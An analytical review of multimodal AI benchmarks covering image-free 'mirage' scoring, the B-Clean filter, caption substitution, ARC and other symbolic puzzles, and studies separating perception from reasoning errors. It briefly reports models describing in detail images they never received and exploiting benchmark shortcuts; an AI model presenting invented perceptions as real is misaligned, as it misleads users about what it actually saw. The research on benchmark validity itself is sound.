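Benchmark makers usually look for redundant images by telling a model that it has no picture and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silent removal. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA without images, but this time told it that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better with silent removal in 23, better with the instruction to guess in five, and equally well in two.

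Their explanation is that the model works in two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question and the options. When it treats the image as present, it makes up a plausible one, drawing on patterns in the benchmark that it would otherwise not use. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the typical questions and answers in these sets during training.

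If Asadi and colleagues are right, filters that rely on models' guesses miss some of the questions with redundant images. But a simpler possible explanation is that a model told to take its best guess puts less effort into the problem. Asadi and colleagues did not examine the model's internal workings, and they acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) describes a method that labels a model's answer to an image question as mirage-like or not by comparing it with the answer the same model gives without the image. The method then tests whether this label can be predicted from the model's internal representations. The label is only a proxy, because a model may use the image and still give the same answer both times. For example, it could examine the diagram of the virus carefully and name the same stages it would have named without it.

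### The chest X-ray model that never saw an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, without the images. They used a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. It was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions. They then trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

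Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, reacted that "something is deeply wrong", but the fault lies in the benchmark, and the experiment reveals little about how the leading models work. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, so it could have learned, for example, which findings were most often the right answer and how the wrong options were usually worded. The radiologists and the other models had no such preparation. The result proves that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, but not that a vision-language model with a high score lacks that ability.

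### Filtering with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing an existing benchmark. Testers first run the models they want to compare on the questions without the images. They then discard every question that any model got right and compare the models, with images, on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 1,302 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA.

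On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% instead of 76.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8% instead of 81.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68%.

We can't conclude that three-quarters of MMMU-Pro can be answered without the images, because B-Clean throws out a question if any of three models gets it right, and some of those answers could be lucky guesses. Suppose the text gives no help on any question and the models guess independently. With ten options, each model has a 90% chance of missing, and all three miss 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, so B-Clean would throw out 27% of the questions. With four options, it would throw out 58%. Some MMMU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options even in the harder version, where the actual chance level is 12.8%. At that level, B-Clean would throw out 34%.

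The number of options therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence on how many were used is mixed. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a set of four-option questions, and the documentation of EvalScope, a testing toolkit, does list a four-option version beside the ten-option and screenshot versions. But their scores with images look low for four options. Vals AI used four options and measured 83.2% for GPT-5.1, 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 6.5 and 13 points higher. Ten options would explain a gap of that size, but so might different prompts. Asadi and colleagues also refer at one point to the models' "reported original accuracies", so they may have taken the scores with images from published results. In that case the mirage score could combine results from tests with different numbers of options.

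Taken at face value, the description allows an estimate of how many questions B-Clean removed because of lucky guesses. The three models averaged 47.4% without images. Corrected for chance with four options, that means they could answer about 30% of the questions from the text. If all three could answer the same 30% and guessed independently on the rest, B-Clean would remove about 70% of the benchmark. It actually removed 75%. More than half of the removed questions would then be sound ones that a model happened to guess. With ten options, the same calculation gives 40% answerable from the text and 60% removed, so the models would also have to know the answers to different questions to reach 75%. Neither estimate is exact, because models tend to make the same mistakes rather than guess independently.

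The filter discards some sound questions by luck, which does little harm to the remaining ones but leaves a small sample. After filtering, GPT-5.1 dropped from second to third on MMMU-Pro, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper presents such changes as a sign that the original rankings were inflated. The gap between the two models was 1.1 points, smaller than the margin of error of about 4.5 points either way for a score near 67% on 428 questions. The other change in ranking, on MedXpertQA-MM, involved the same two models and a two-point gap.

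The filtered scores are also the best evidence in the paper that models use images. None of the three models answered any of the 428 questions correctly without the image, but GPT-5.1 answered two-thirds of them correctly with it. A model that ignored the images would have done no better than chance. On the 240 MicroVQA questions left after filtering, however, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 23.2%, while random guessing among five options would score 20%. Seeing the microscope images apparently gave the models almost no help on these questions. Some of them may also have wrong answer keys, since a filter that keeps only questions models fail on tends to keep such questions.

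Asadi and colleagues do not argue that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. They treat B-Clean scores as relative because the surviving questions depend on which models took part, and they warn against comparing these scores with those of models that did not. They recommend that every multimodal test include a run without images, and that benchmark makers keep their questions private or replace them regularly. The commentary *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* also treats the results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not of the models' eyesight, and suggests questions whose correct answer changes when the image changes. It cites one such test, the mathematical benchmark HC-M3D, on which GPT-4o's performance barely changed when important details in the images were moved.

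Another remedy is to choose problems that need the image. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems that eight experts picked from competitions, textbooks and other open materials. The experts discarded problems whose images were decorative or repeated the text. Engineering and physics supplied 205 of the 283, while many candidates in mathematics and biology were excluded because they could be answered from the text alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score on problems with a written answer, at 38.3%. The experts also kept some problems that can be solved without the image but take much longer reasoning that way.

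### Replacing the image with a description

Removing an image shows what a model can do with the question alone, while replacing it with a caption shows how much of the image's contribution a written description can supply. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), which introduces the everyday visual benchmark VisReason, compares Qwen3-VL-32B's scores with the original images and with captions written by Qwen-VL-Max. The captions lowered the score by less than 6.35% on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista, but by 48.12% on VisReason.

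The last figure must be the share of the original score that was lost, not percentage points, because no model in the paper scored above 47.5% on VisReason even with the images. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 22.1% on VisReason with images, so if that was the version used, it lost between ten and eleven points. The 6.35% is presumably also a share of the original score. The contrast between the benchmarks is still large, but the losses are not six points and 48 points.

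Together, the mirage scores and the caption result give a rough idea of where a score on MMMU-Pro comes from. GPT-5.1 kept about 63% of its score with no image and no description, and Qwen3-VL-32B kept more than 93% with a caption. If one model behaved in both ways, about 30% of its score would depend on information in the image that a caption could convey, and only the last few per cent would require the picture itself. The two figures come from different models in different tests, and the first includes lucky guesses, so the split could be quite different for a single model.

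There is a good case that a model that solves a problem from a caption reasons visually. Writing the caption required looking at the image, which a vision model did in this experiment. If one person describes the jug and the scale from the earlier example over the phone, and another works out that the jug weighs 400 g, they have solved a visual problem together, and the second person has done real reasoning. Most vision-language models work similarly within a single system, encoding the image once and then reasoning in words.

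VisReason treats this as inference through language, which it distinguishes from reasoning directly on visual evidence. The distinction matters when the solver cannot know in advance which details are important. Someone describing a jug on a scale will naturally mention the waterline and the needle, but someone describing two nearly identical drawings of a kitchen will probably not mention that a cup handle points left in one and right in the other. To find the differences, the solver has to go back and forth between the drawings, using what they have seen so far to decide where to look next, and no caption written beforehand can replace that process.

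But a large loss with captions does not prove that a question requires this kind of looking. A caption for a Sudoku grid that omits a few numbers makes the puzzle impossible, although a complete list of the numbers would be enough to solve it without the picture. VisReason includes Sudoku grids and board-game positions as well as pairs of pictures to compare, so some of the 48% may reflect incomplete captions. The small losses on the STEM tests are easier to interpret, because ordinary captions, though incomplete, preserved nearly everything that Qwen3-VL-32B needed. Its scores there are therefore very weak evidence of whether it can search an image for details that a caption leaves out.

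## How do symbolic puzzles try to take knowledge out of the test?

Psychologists met the problem of missing knowledge long before AI researchers did. Someone who can't define a rare word on an intelligence test may reason perfectly well and simply have grown up with few books or with another language. In the 1930s the British psychologist John C. Raven got round this by leaving words out. Each of his progressive matrices is a grid of drawn patterns with the last cell empty, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it from a set of options. This small matrix works the same way, with words in place of the drawings:

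| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| one white circle | two grey circles | three black circles |
| one grey square | two black squares | three white squares |
| one black triangle | two white triangles | ? |

The shape stays the same along each row and the number rises from one to three, so the missing cell contains three triangles. Every complete row and column has one white, one grey and one black cell, and the last row and last column both lack grey, so the triangles are grey.

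The solver needs no knowledge of the world beyond how to count and tell shapes and shades apart. They must work out which features matter and combine three rules. Symbolic puzzles for AI systems are designed the same way.

### The flaw in RAVEN

In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues published RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrices for training and testing neural networks. Each matrix has eight answer options, and the program made each wrong one by changing a single feature of the right answer.

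For the matrix above, this method could produce seven wrong options alongside the correct three grey triangles: three grey circles, three grey squares, three white triangles, three black triangles, one grey triangle, two grey triangles and four grey triangles. Six of the eight options are triangles, six are grey, and five contain three shapes. Anyone who picks the most common value of each feature gets the correct answer without looking at the matrix.

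Sheng Hu and colleagues showed that networks could learn this shortcut. Networks they trained on the eight options alone picked the right one most of the time. Their repaired version, Impartial-RAVEN, balances the options. For the matrix above, the eight options could be every combination of number (two or three), shape (triangles or squares) and colour (grey or black). Each value then appears in four options, so counting how often a value appears gives no clue. On this version, the networks that saw only the options scored about 12.5%, the chance level.

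The shortcut resembles the problem of redundant images in STEM tests, where the wording of a question can give away the answer, except that here the answer options did. Using it required no knowledge of the world, so a puzzle can be free of specialist knowledge and still fail to measure reasoning.

### Why Chollet built ARC

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet raised a broader objection to existing tests. He argued that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building their own knowledge of the task into the system or letting it practise millions of times. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and comparing systems that start with the same knowledge and get the same small amount of practice.

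His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puts this into effect. A solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids made of coloured squares, and must work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then produce the output for a new input. In one invented example, every input contains several rectangles and every output keeps only the largest. Each task has its own rule, and the tasks for the final test are secret. There are no options to choose from, so RAVEN's shortcut and lucky guesses are of little use.

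Chollet's ARC assumes only a short list of things that people grasp from early childhood: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, how to count, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, calls these "core knowledge priors". Because the list is public, anyone can check whether a task requires anything else.

People do well on these tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the secret tasks of the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the makers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. This shows that people can solve every task without training, but not that a typical person would score 100%, since a task that only two of ten people solved would also qualify.

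ARC is only partly a multimodal test. Its grids are tables of numbers that stand for colours, and testers usually send them to language models as text. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can find rules than that it can interpret images.

### ARC scores in 2026

ARC Prize runs a yearly contest in which systems must work offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner solved 24% of the secret ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Commercial models, which don't have these limits, did somewhat better. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, the best verified score for a commercial model. Yi-Chia Chen's system won the contest on December 4, 2026, with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

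*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model work separately on a task, writing and testing programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many design and training choices, none of which was decisive alone.

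ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan moves. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its internal reasoning from one move to the next.

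| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with 81.2%. The games use only the core knowledge priors, so differences in factual knowledge can't explain gaps of 30 to 48 points within a single model. The gaps come from memory, so a puzzle that needs no facts can still depend heavily on how much of its own earlier work a solver can consult.

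ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and used them to plan its moves.

### Puzzles as pictures: PuzzleVQA, MME-Reasoning and VisuLogic

Other benchmarks present the puzzle as a picture, so they also test perception. PuzzleVQA, which Chia and colleagues published in 2024, uses abstract patterns of colours, numbers, shapes and sizes. The solver has to work out the pattern and fill in the missing part. Chia and colleagues also gave models hints one step at a time to find out where they went wrong.

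Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MME-Reasoning* that all of PuzzleVQA's questions are inductive, meaning that the solver infers a rule from examples. Their benchmark adds deduction, which applies a known rule to reach a conclusion, and abduction, which works back from a result to its possible causes. It has 1,188 questions and allows knowledge up to secondary school level. Nearly a third of the questions come from school subjects, including puzzles about chemical reactions and family trees in genetics. This limit is looser than ARC's, but reasonable for models that have already learned school science.

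The best model in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 60.2% on MME-Reasoning. MME-Reasoning describes abduction as the main bottleneck because closed models scored on average 5.4 points lower on it than on deduction, and open models 9.8 points lower. The three best models, however, had more trouble with induction, the kind of reasoning that Raven's matrices and ARC require. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.0% on deduction, 62.8% on abduction and 51.7% on induction.

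*VisuLogic*, from April 2025, is much harder. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 four-option puzzles from public websites. They wanted puzzles that are hard to put into words, so that a model could not turn the picture into a description and reason from that. The puzzles ask about features such as changes in the number of lines or dots, folded and rotated solids, symmetry and overlaid figures.

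The best of the 20 vision-language models tested off the shelf scored 28.1%. If 20 models guessed at random on 1,000 four-option questions, the highest score would be about 27.6% on average, so nearly every model in the comparison could have been guessing.

Xu and colleagues gave eight text-only models a GPT-4o description of each VisuLogic picture. The models scored between 22.8% and 28.0%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that text is not enough to solve the puzzles. But GPT-4o scored only 26.3% with the pictures themselves, so replacing them with descriptions could hardly lower the score. Caption substitution can be informative on MMMU, where models do well with images, but it wasn't on VisuLogic in 2025.

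People found VisuLogic hard too. A hundred graduate students in science and engineering each answered ten puzzles, with two to five minutes per puzzle, and got 51.4% right. Corrected for guessing, that is about 35%.

Later scores are no better. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad and colleagues, 2026) lists seven open models with scores from 15.2% to 27.5%. The researchers trained the strongest one themselves to use internal visual sketches while reasoning. All seven have far fewer parameters than the leading commercial systems of late 2026, so these scores don't show how those systems would do. The highest score in either paper is 31.1%, from a model that Xu and colleagues had trained on similar puzzles.

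### How VisualPuzzles chose its questions

VisualPuzzles falls between ARC and VisuLogic in difficulty, and its makers did the most to measure whether they had kept knowledge out. They drew its 1,168 four-option questions from five places:

| Source | Questions |
|---|---|
| MATH-Vision, a benchmark of mathematical problems with images | 293 |
| SMART-101, a benchmark of children's puzzles | 247 |
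| Chinese civil service exam, logic section | 224 |
| Textbooks and online resources | 210 |
| VASR, a benchmark of analogies between pictured situations | 194 |

The civil service questions had to be translated into English. For the SMART-101 items, the makers kept the images and wrote new questions. Annotators then removed anything that required advanced mathematics, specialist knowledge or particular facts, and kept the wording simple. In 57% of the questions, the four options are pictures.

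Almost two-thirds of the questions therefore come from existing benchmarks, which may be in models' training data. The VASR items, about a sixth of the set, are also not abstract, since they ask how one pictured situation relates to another, which takes some familiarity with what people do and why. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark still depends on basic familiarity with everyday objects and scenes.

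Each question belongs to one of five categories. Algorithmic questions (262) involve following a procedure, like counting the triangles and squares in the earlier example. Analogical questions (211) ask how two things are related, and deductive questions (200) ask what follows from given premises. Inductive questions (209) ask for the rule behind a pattern, as Raven's matrices do. Spatial questions (286) involve shapes, directions and distances.

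### Does VisualPuzzles need less knowledge?

Song and colleagues took 50 random questions each from MMMU and VisualPuzzles and had GPT-4o list the concepts a solver would need to know. Two people checked and corrected the lists. A typical entry for MMMU was an explanation of arbitrage pricing theory, a model of investment returns, while one for VisualPuzzles was the meaning of distance in geometry. The lists averaged 3.9 concepts per question for MMMU and 1.1 for VisualPuzzles.

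The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. The count is imprecise, though, because it depends on how finely GPT-4o divides a topic into concepts. Arbitrage pricing theory, for example, could count as one concept or four. Annotators were also told to delete entries that tested a skill or a problem-solving technique. That rule would probably have excluded knowing to check a row of figures for symmetry.

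The researchers then asked the models the listed knowledge questions. Many models answered more than 90% of the questions for VisualPuzzles correctly, while most answered fewer than 60% of those for MMMU correctly. Among open models, the correlation between this knowledge score and accuracy on the benchmark was 0.8 for MMMU and 0.4 for VisualPuzzles. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in benchmark scores that is associated with knowledge, about 64% for MMMU and 16% for VisualPuzzles.

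That fits the makers' claim that knowledge holds models back much more on MMMU than on the puzzles. But part of the contrast is statistical. If nearly all models answer nearly every knowledge question correctly, their knowledge scores hardly differ, which limits how strongly those scores can correlate with anything. The puzzles' list also has only about 55 questions (50 puzzles with 1.1 entries each), so chance has a large effect on each model's knowledge score. The 0.8 correlation on MMMU doesn't prove that knowledge produced the better results, because larger models tend to have more knowledge and reason better, and either could raise the score.

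To measure how much reasoning the puzzles need, researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash write step-by-step solutions to 200 questions each from VisualPuzzles and MMMU. A language model then sorted the steps into logical reasoning and everything else. Logical steps made up 82.1% of the total on VisualPuzzles and 71.5% on MMMU.

This is the weakest of the three measurements. Models produced both the solutions and the labels, and people checked the solutions only for completeness. GPT-4o gets about 41% of the puzzles right, so many of the steps probably belong to failed attempts. The instruction to solve each question in first-order logic, a formal language for stating premises and conclusions, must also have raised the share of logical steps on both benchmarks. On the same puzzles, the two models' shares were 87.0% and 77.3%, a difference almost as large as the one between the benchmarks.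 The share of logical steps also doesn't measure difficulty, since a puzzle with a single obvious inference would score 100%.

Together, the measurements make it very likely that VisualPuzzles requires less factual knowledge than MMMU, but they are much weaker evidence that it requires more reasoning.

### How models and people scored on VisualPuzzles

The 70 volunteers, all at college level, each answered a random share of the puzzles and took 78 seconds per puzzle on average. Their median score was 75.0%, and the fifth percentile, the score that 95% of volunteers beat, was 57.5%. No model reached the fifth percentile, including o4-mini, the best one tested.

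| Category | Human 5th percentile | Human median | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 68.1% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Analogical | 25.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Deductive | 37.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Inductive | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Spatial | 59.1% | 90.0% | 45.5% |
| All | 57.5% | 75.0% | 57.0% |

o4-mini's overall score was half a point below the volunteers' fifth percentile, a gap far smaller than the sampling margin. It also fell below the fifth percentile on algorithmic and spatial puzzles, but it scored well above it on the other three kinds and slightly better than the median volunteer on analogies. The human percentiles are also rough, because the fifth percentile among 70 people depends on the three or four lowest scorers. For induction it was 0.0%, which suggests that some volunteers saw only a handful of inductive puzzles.

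Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet less on the puzzles than on expert questions. It scored 48.3% on the puzzles without its thinking mode and 48.2% with it, and its answers in the two modes were nearly identical in wording. On MMMU, thinking mode raised its score from 71.8% to 75.0%. The model usually started from the options on MMMU and eliminated the unlikely ones, while on the puzzles it mostly worked out an answer first and then looked for it among the options. This is some evidence that elimination inflates scores less on puzzles, though it comes from one model.

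Song and colleagues also found that questions with picture options were much harder than those with text options. On hard questions, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 58% right with text options and 20% with pictures, while the volunteers got 73% and 40%. The researchers attribute this to having to compare several images. But 127 of the 145 hard questions with picture options are inductive, and none of the 33 with text options are, so the gap may be due as much to the type of puzzle as to the answer format.

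All these model scores are now out of date. In the twenty months after o4-mini's release, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91%, and nothing suggests that VisualPuzzles would have stayed difficult for the same models.

### What is left when the facts are gone

Puzzles that require no outside facts still require knowledge of their own conventions. Someone who has never seen a matrix puzzle has to discover that the rows and columns follow rules, that the shading may matter, and that the exact position of a shape probably doesn't. An experienced solver already knows this. Candidates for the Chinese civil service exam study its figure questions from practice books, which teach them to count lines and enclosed areas and to look for axes of symmetry.

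VisuLogic offers some evidence of how much knowing what to look for matters. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write hints that pointed towards the solution without giving the answer. With these hints, students' accuracy rose from 51.4% to 83.6%, and reached 100% on puzzles about position, so many of them could evidently do the reasoning once they knew what to look for. Models given the same hints gained only four to nine points and stayed below 40%, so they had a bigger problem than not knowing what to look for.

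Practice has long complicated Raven's test too, since people tend to score higher the second time they take it. The political scientist James Flynn found that average scores had also risen steeply over the decades. Dutch military recruits in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher on a set of Raven's matrices than recruits had 30 years earlier. Few researchers believe that a population became that much more intelligent in a generation. More schooling and greater familiarity with abstract diagrams are among the usual explanations, and a test without words was supposed to leave out the effects of both.

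Test makers can reduce the advantage of experience by stating the rules. MME-Reasoning prints them next to puzzles such as Number Bridge, a Japanese puzzle about connecting islands, so that a solver who has never seen one can start on equal terms. This works for games with fixed rules but not for matrices or ARC tasks, where the solver has to find the rule.

AI systems can also practise on a scale that no person can. MME-Reasoning uses code to generate Sudokus, mazes and bridge puzzles at several levels of difficulty, which protects the test against memorised answers, but the same code can produce endless training puzzles. The best systems in the 2025 ARC contest needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. In 2026, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A model that small can hold very little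 general knowledge, so ARC does seem to avoid testing it. But Chollet's other condition was that systems should get little practice, and secret tasks can't enforce that. They stop a system from seeing the answers in advance, but developers can still train it on as many similar puzzles as they can produce.

Such practice carries over to other puzzles to varying degrees. Xu and colleagues trained a 38-billion-parameter model on 4,296 puzzles of the same types as VisuLogic's, rewarding it for correct answers. Its VisuLogic score rose from 25.5% to 31.1%, a small but clear gain over guessing. Luo and colleagues trained a model on material that included tasks from VSP, a test of visual planning, but none from VisuLogic. Its score rose from 9.3% to 78.0% on VSP and from 25.6% to 27.5% on VisuLogic.

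## When a model fails a visual puzzle, is the fault in seeing or in reasoning?

One puzzle in *PuzzleVQA* (Chia, Toh and colleagues, 2024) shows a hexagon with six coloured parts. Going anticlockwise, they are green, orange, a part with a question mark, green, orange and blue. Opposite parts have the same colour, so the missing one is blue. GPT-4V answered green.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly. A model that mistook the blue part for green and then applied the right rule would answer green. So would a model that saw every colour correctly but assumed that green and orange alternate. If most failures on a benchmark come from misread colours, a low score reflects poor perception, and the model may still reason well.

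To locate the fault, researchers have read the model's written working and labelled the mistake, given the model the correct result of one step to see whether it can finish, or let it reason for longer.

### Labelling errors

Song and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, gave on VisualPuzzles. They attributed 56 to reasoning, 21 to perception and 17 to misjudged positions or orientations. The other six were misunderstandings of the text or image and refusals to answer. The researchers conclude that reasoning is the greatest challenge for models on these puzzles.

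With 100 errors, the share attributed to reasoning has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The boundaries between the categories add more uncertainty than this. Telling which way an object faces depends partly on seeing it, and if spatial errors count as perception errors, perception's share rises to 38%. In one puzzle about the arrangement of chairs, Claude wrote that all four options were correct as far as the angle was concerned, then picked the one with the "cleanest profile view". Song and colleagues describe this as shallow reasoning that fails to engage with how the chairs are arranged. But a model that couldn't make out the arrangement would probably have written something similar.

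Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, found nearly the opposite on three sets of ARC-style puzzles. Mini-ARC uses small coloured grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the model must decide whether a drawing shares a concept with a set of other drawings, and in ACRE it must work out which objects make a board light up. The researchers hand-labelled 120 errors, made by GPT-4o on the first two sets and by LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, on ACRE. They attributed 103 (86%) to perception.

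The two studies used different puzzles and models, and perhaps different labelling rules. Wang and colleagues divided each solution into four steps: seeing the examples, inferring the rule, seeing the test item and applying the rule. They assigned each error to the earliest step that failed, so a reply that misread a grid and also drew a bad inference counted as a perception error. If they had classified errors by the most serious mistake, some of these would have counted as reasoning errors. Li and colleagues blamed perception for only 12% of the errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made on MMR-Life's everyday scenes, compared with 86% in Wang and colleagues' study.

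Even with a clear labelling rule, the labeller sees only the model's written reply. For the hexagon puzzle, GPT-4V wrote that orange, green and blue each appeared twice in alternating parts, and that the missing colour should be the one not next to the gap. In fact, blue appears only once, the real rule is about opposite parts, and green is next to the gap. Chia and colleagues blame incomplete perception, which they think led to a mistake in deduction, but someone else could reasonably blame the invented rule.

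A model's reply also doesn't reliably show what it took in from the image. Asadi and colleagues withheld images and found that models can describe in detail pictures they never received, so a fluent description is weak evidence of seeing. Conversely, a model may encode a shape correctly but name it wrongly, which would look like a perception error.

There is some reason to take a model's written working seriously. Luo and colleagues studied four small models that insert internal visual steps between passages of written reasoning, and recorded each model's working on 100 questions. Deleting the visual steps, shuffling them or replacing them with steps from another question had little effect on how likely the model was to give its original answer. Doing the same to the written passages usually lowered that likelihood much more. In these models, the text carries much of the computation that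 leads to the answer. The experiment didn't test whether the text describes the image accurately.

Because labelling by hand is slow, recent studies have used models to do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some with images. Claude Fable 5.2 examined 1,492 cases in which a model had failed a question and attributed 73% of the wrong answers to perception. Gemini 4 Carbon then labelled the same cases, chose the same cause 84% of the time and attributed 72% to perception. This agreement suggests that the two judges applied the categories consistently, but they read the same replies and could have made the same mistakes, and no human annotators validated the labels. Kelly and colleagues also found 42 failures on simple text tasks, mostly by small models, in which the model worked out the correct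 result but gave a different final answer.

### Supplying the missing step

An experiment can avoid having to interpret a model's reply by giving the model part of the solution. PuzzleVQA suits such experiments because a program generates its 2,000 puzzles from templates, so the correct description, rule and deduction for each puzzle are known.

Chia and colleagues added these as hints, one at a time. For the hexagon, the first hint lists the colours in order. The second adds that opposite parts have the same colour. The last adds that the missing part is opposite a blue one, so the model only has to fill in the colour.

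Without hints, GPT-4V scored 46.4% on puzzles about a single concept, such as colour or size, where random guessing would earn about 27%. On a smaller sample from the whole benchmark, 23 university students averaged 91.6% and GPT-4V 47.5%. When GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, were given the correct description of the picture and the correct rule, they solved almost every puzzle. They could apply a rule but had trouble seeing the picture and finding the pattern. LLaVA-13B and Google's Gemini Pro improved most when they were also given the deduction, so they had trouble even applying the rule.

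The experiment doesn't fully separate seeing from reasoning. Giving the model a list of six colours in order means it doesn't have to read them from the picture, but the list also leaves out irrelevant details, such as the size of the hexagon or the lengths of its sides. Choosing which features to attend to is part of finding the rule, so some of the gain from a description may come from help with reasoning. The hints were also cumulative, so no model received the rule without the description. That test would have shown whether a model that knows what to look for can find it in the picture. Chia and colleagues call their results an optimistic upper bound.

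*The Jumping Reasoning Curve?* (Toh, Chia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, tested o1, OpenAI's first model that reasons at length before it answers. When given the correct description, o1 beat GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo by 18–20%, and the researchers conclude that its main remaining bottleneck was perception. The scores without hints fit this conclusion. Without answer options, GPT-4o solved 48.0% of the puzzles about colours and numbers and o1 solved 97.0%, but on puzzles about shapes they scored 51.5% and 54.5%. Printed digits are easy to read, so o1's better reasoning could raise its score there, but it made almost no difference where the model had to tell shapes apart.

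### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

ARC puzzles allow a more direct comparison, because a coloured grid can also be written as a table of numbers. Wang and colleagues note that people find the table much harder than the picture, since they can no longer see the objects at a glance. For language models, the table has the advantage of giving the exact value of every cell. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models often misread single cells in a picture of a 20×20 grid, confusing them with their neighbours. It proposes letting a model use both formats, since each has its own strengths.

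Wang and colleagues tested how much written descriptions of the pictures help models solve visual puzzles. In the ordinary setup, the model answers directly from the pictures. In the two-stage setup, a model first describes each picture separately, so that no description can reveal the rule connecting them. The model solving the puzzle then receives both the pictures and the descriptions.

GPT-4o's score rose from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO when it used descriptions it had written itself. The researchers attribute the gain solely to better perception, which is too strong a claim because the extra stage also gives the model more written working, and the prompt directs it to look for the objects, colours and shapes that people notice. Their other experiment is more convincing. On ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.0% from the pictures, 34.5% with its own descriptions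 and 82.5% with GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o scored 93.0% from the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore do most of the reasoning when it had descriptions from a stronger model.

The hand labels for GPT-4o on 50 Mini-ARC tasks add something that the overall scores hide.

| Outcome | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning error | 5 | 13 |
| Correct | 6 | 13 |

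The descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but GPT-4o solved only seven more tasks. In both setups, it solved about half of the tasks it perceived correctly: six of 11 with pictures only and 13 of 26 with descriptions. Perception was the more common obstacle, but GPT-4o would still have failed many of these puzzles with perfect perception. Because each failure is counted only at the earliest failed step, the first column omits most of the reasoning errors that would have followed.

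A system can also solve many ARC puzzles with visual methods and no language. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each task as turning one image into another. They trained a vision model on ARC data alone, then trained it further on the examples in each new task. It solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1, close to average human performance. The result does little to explain why vision-language models fail these puzzles.

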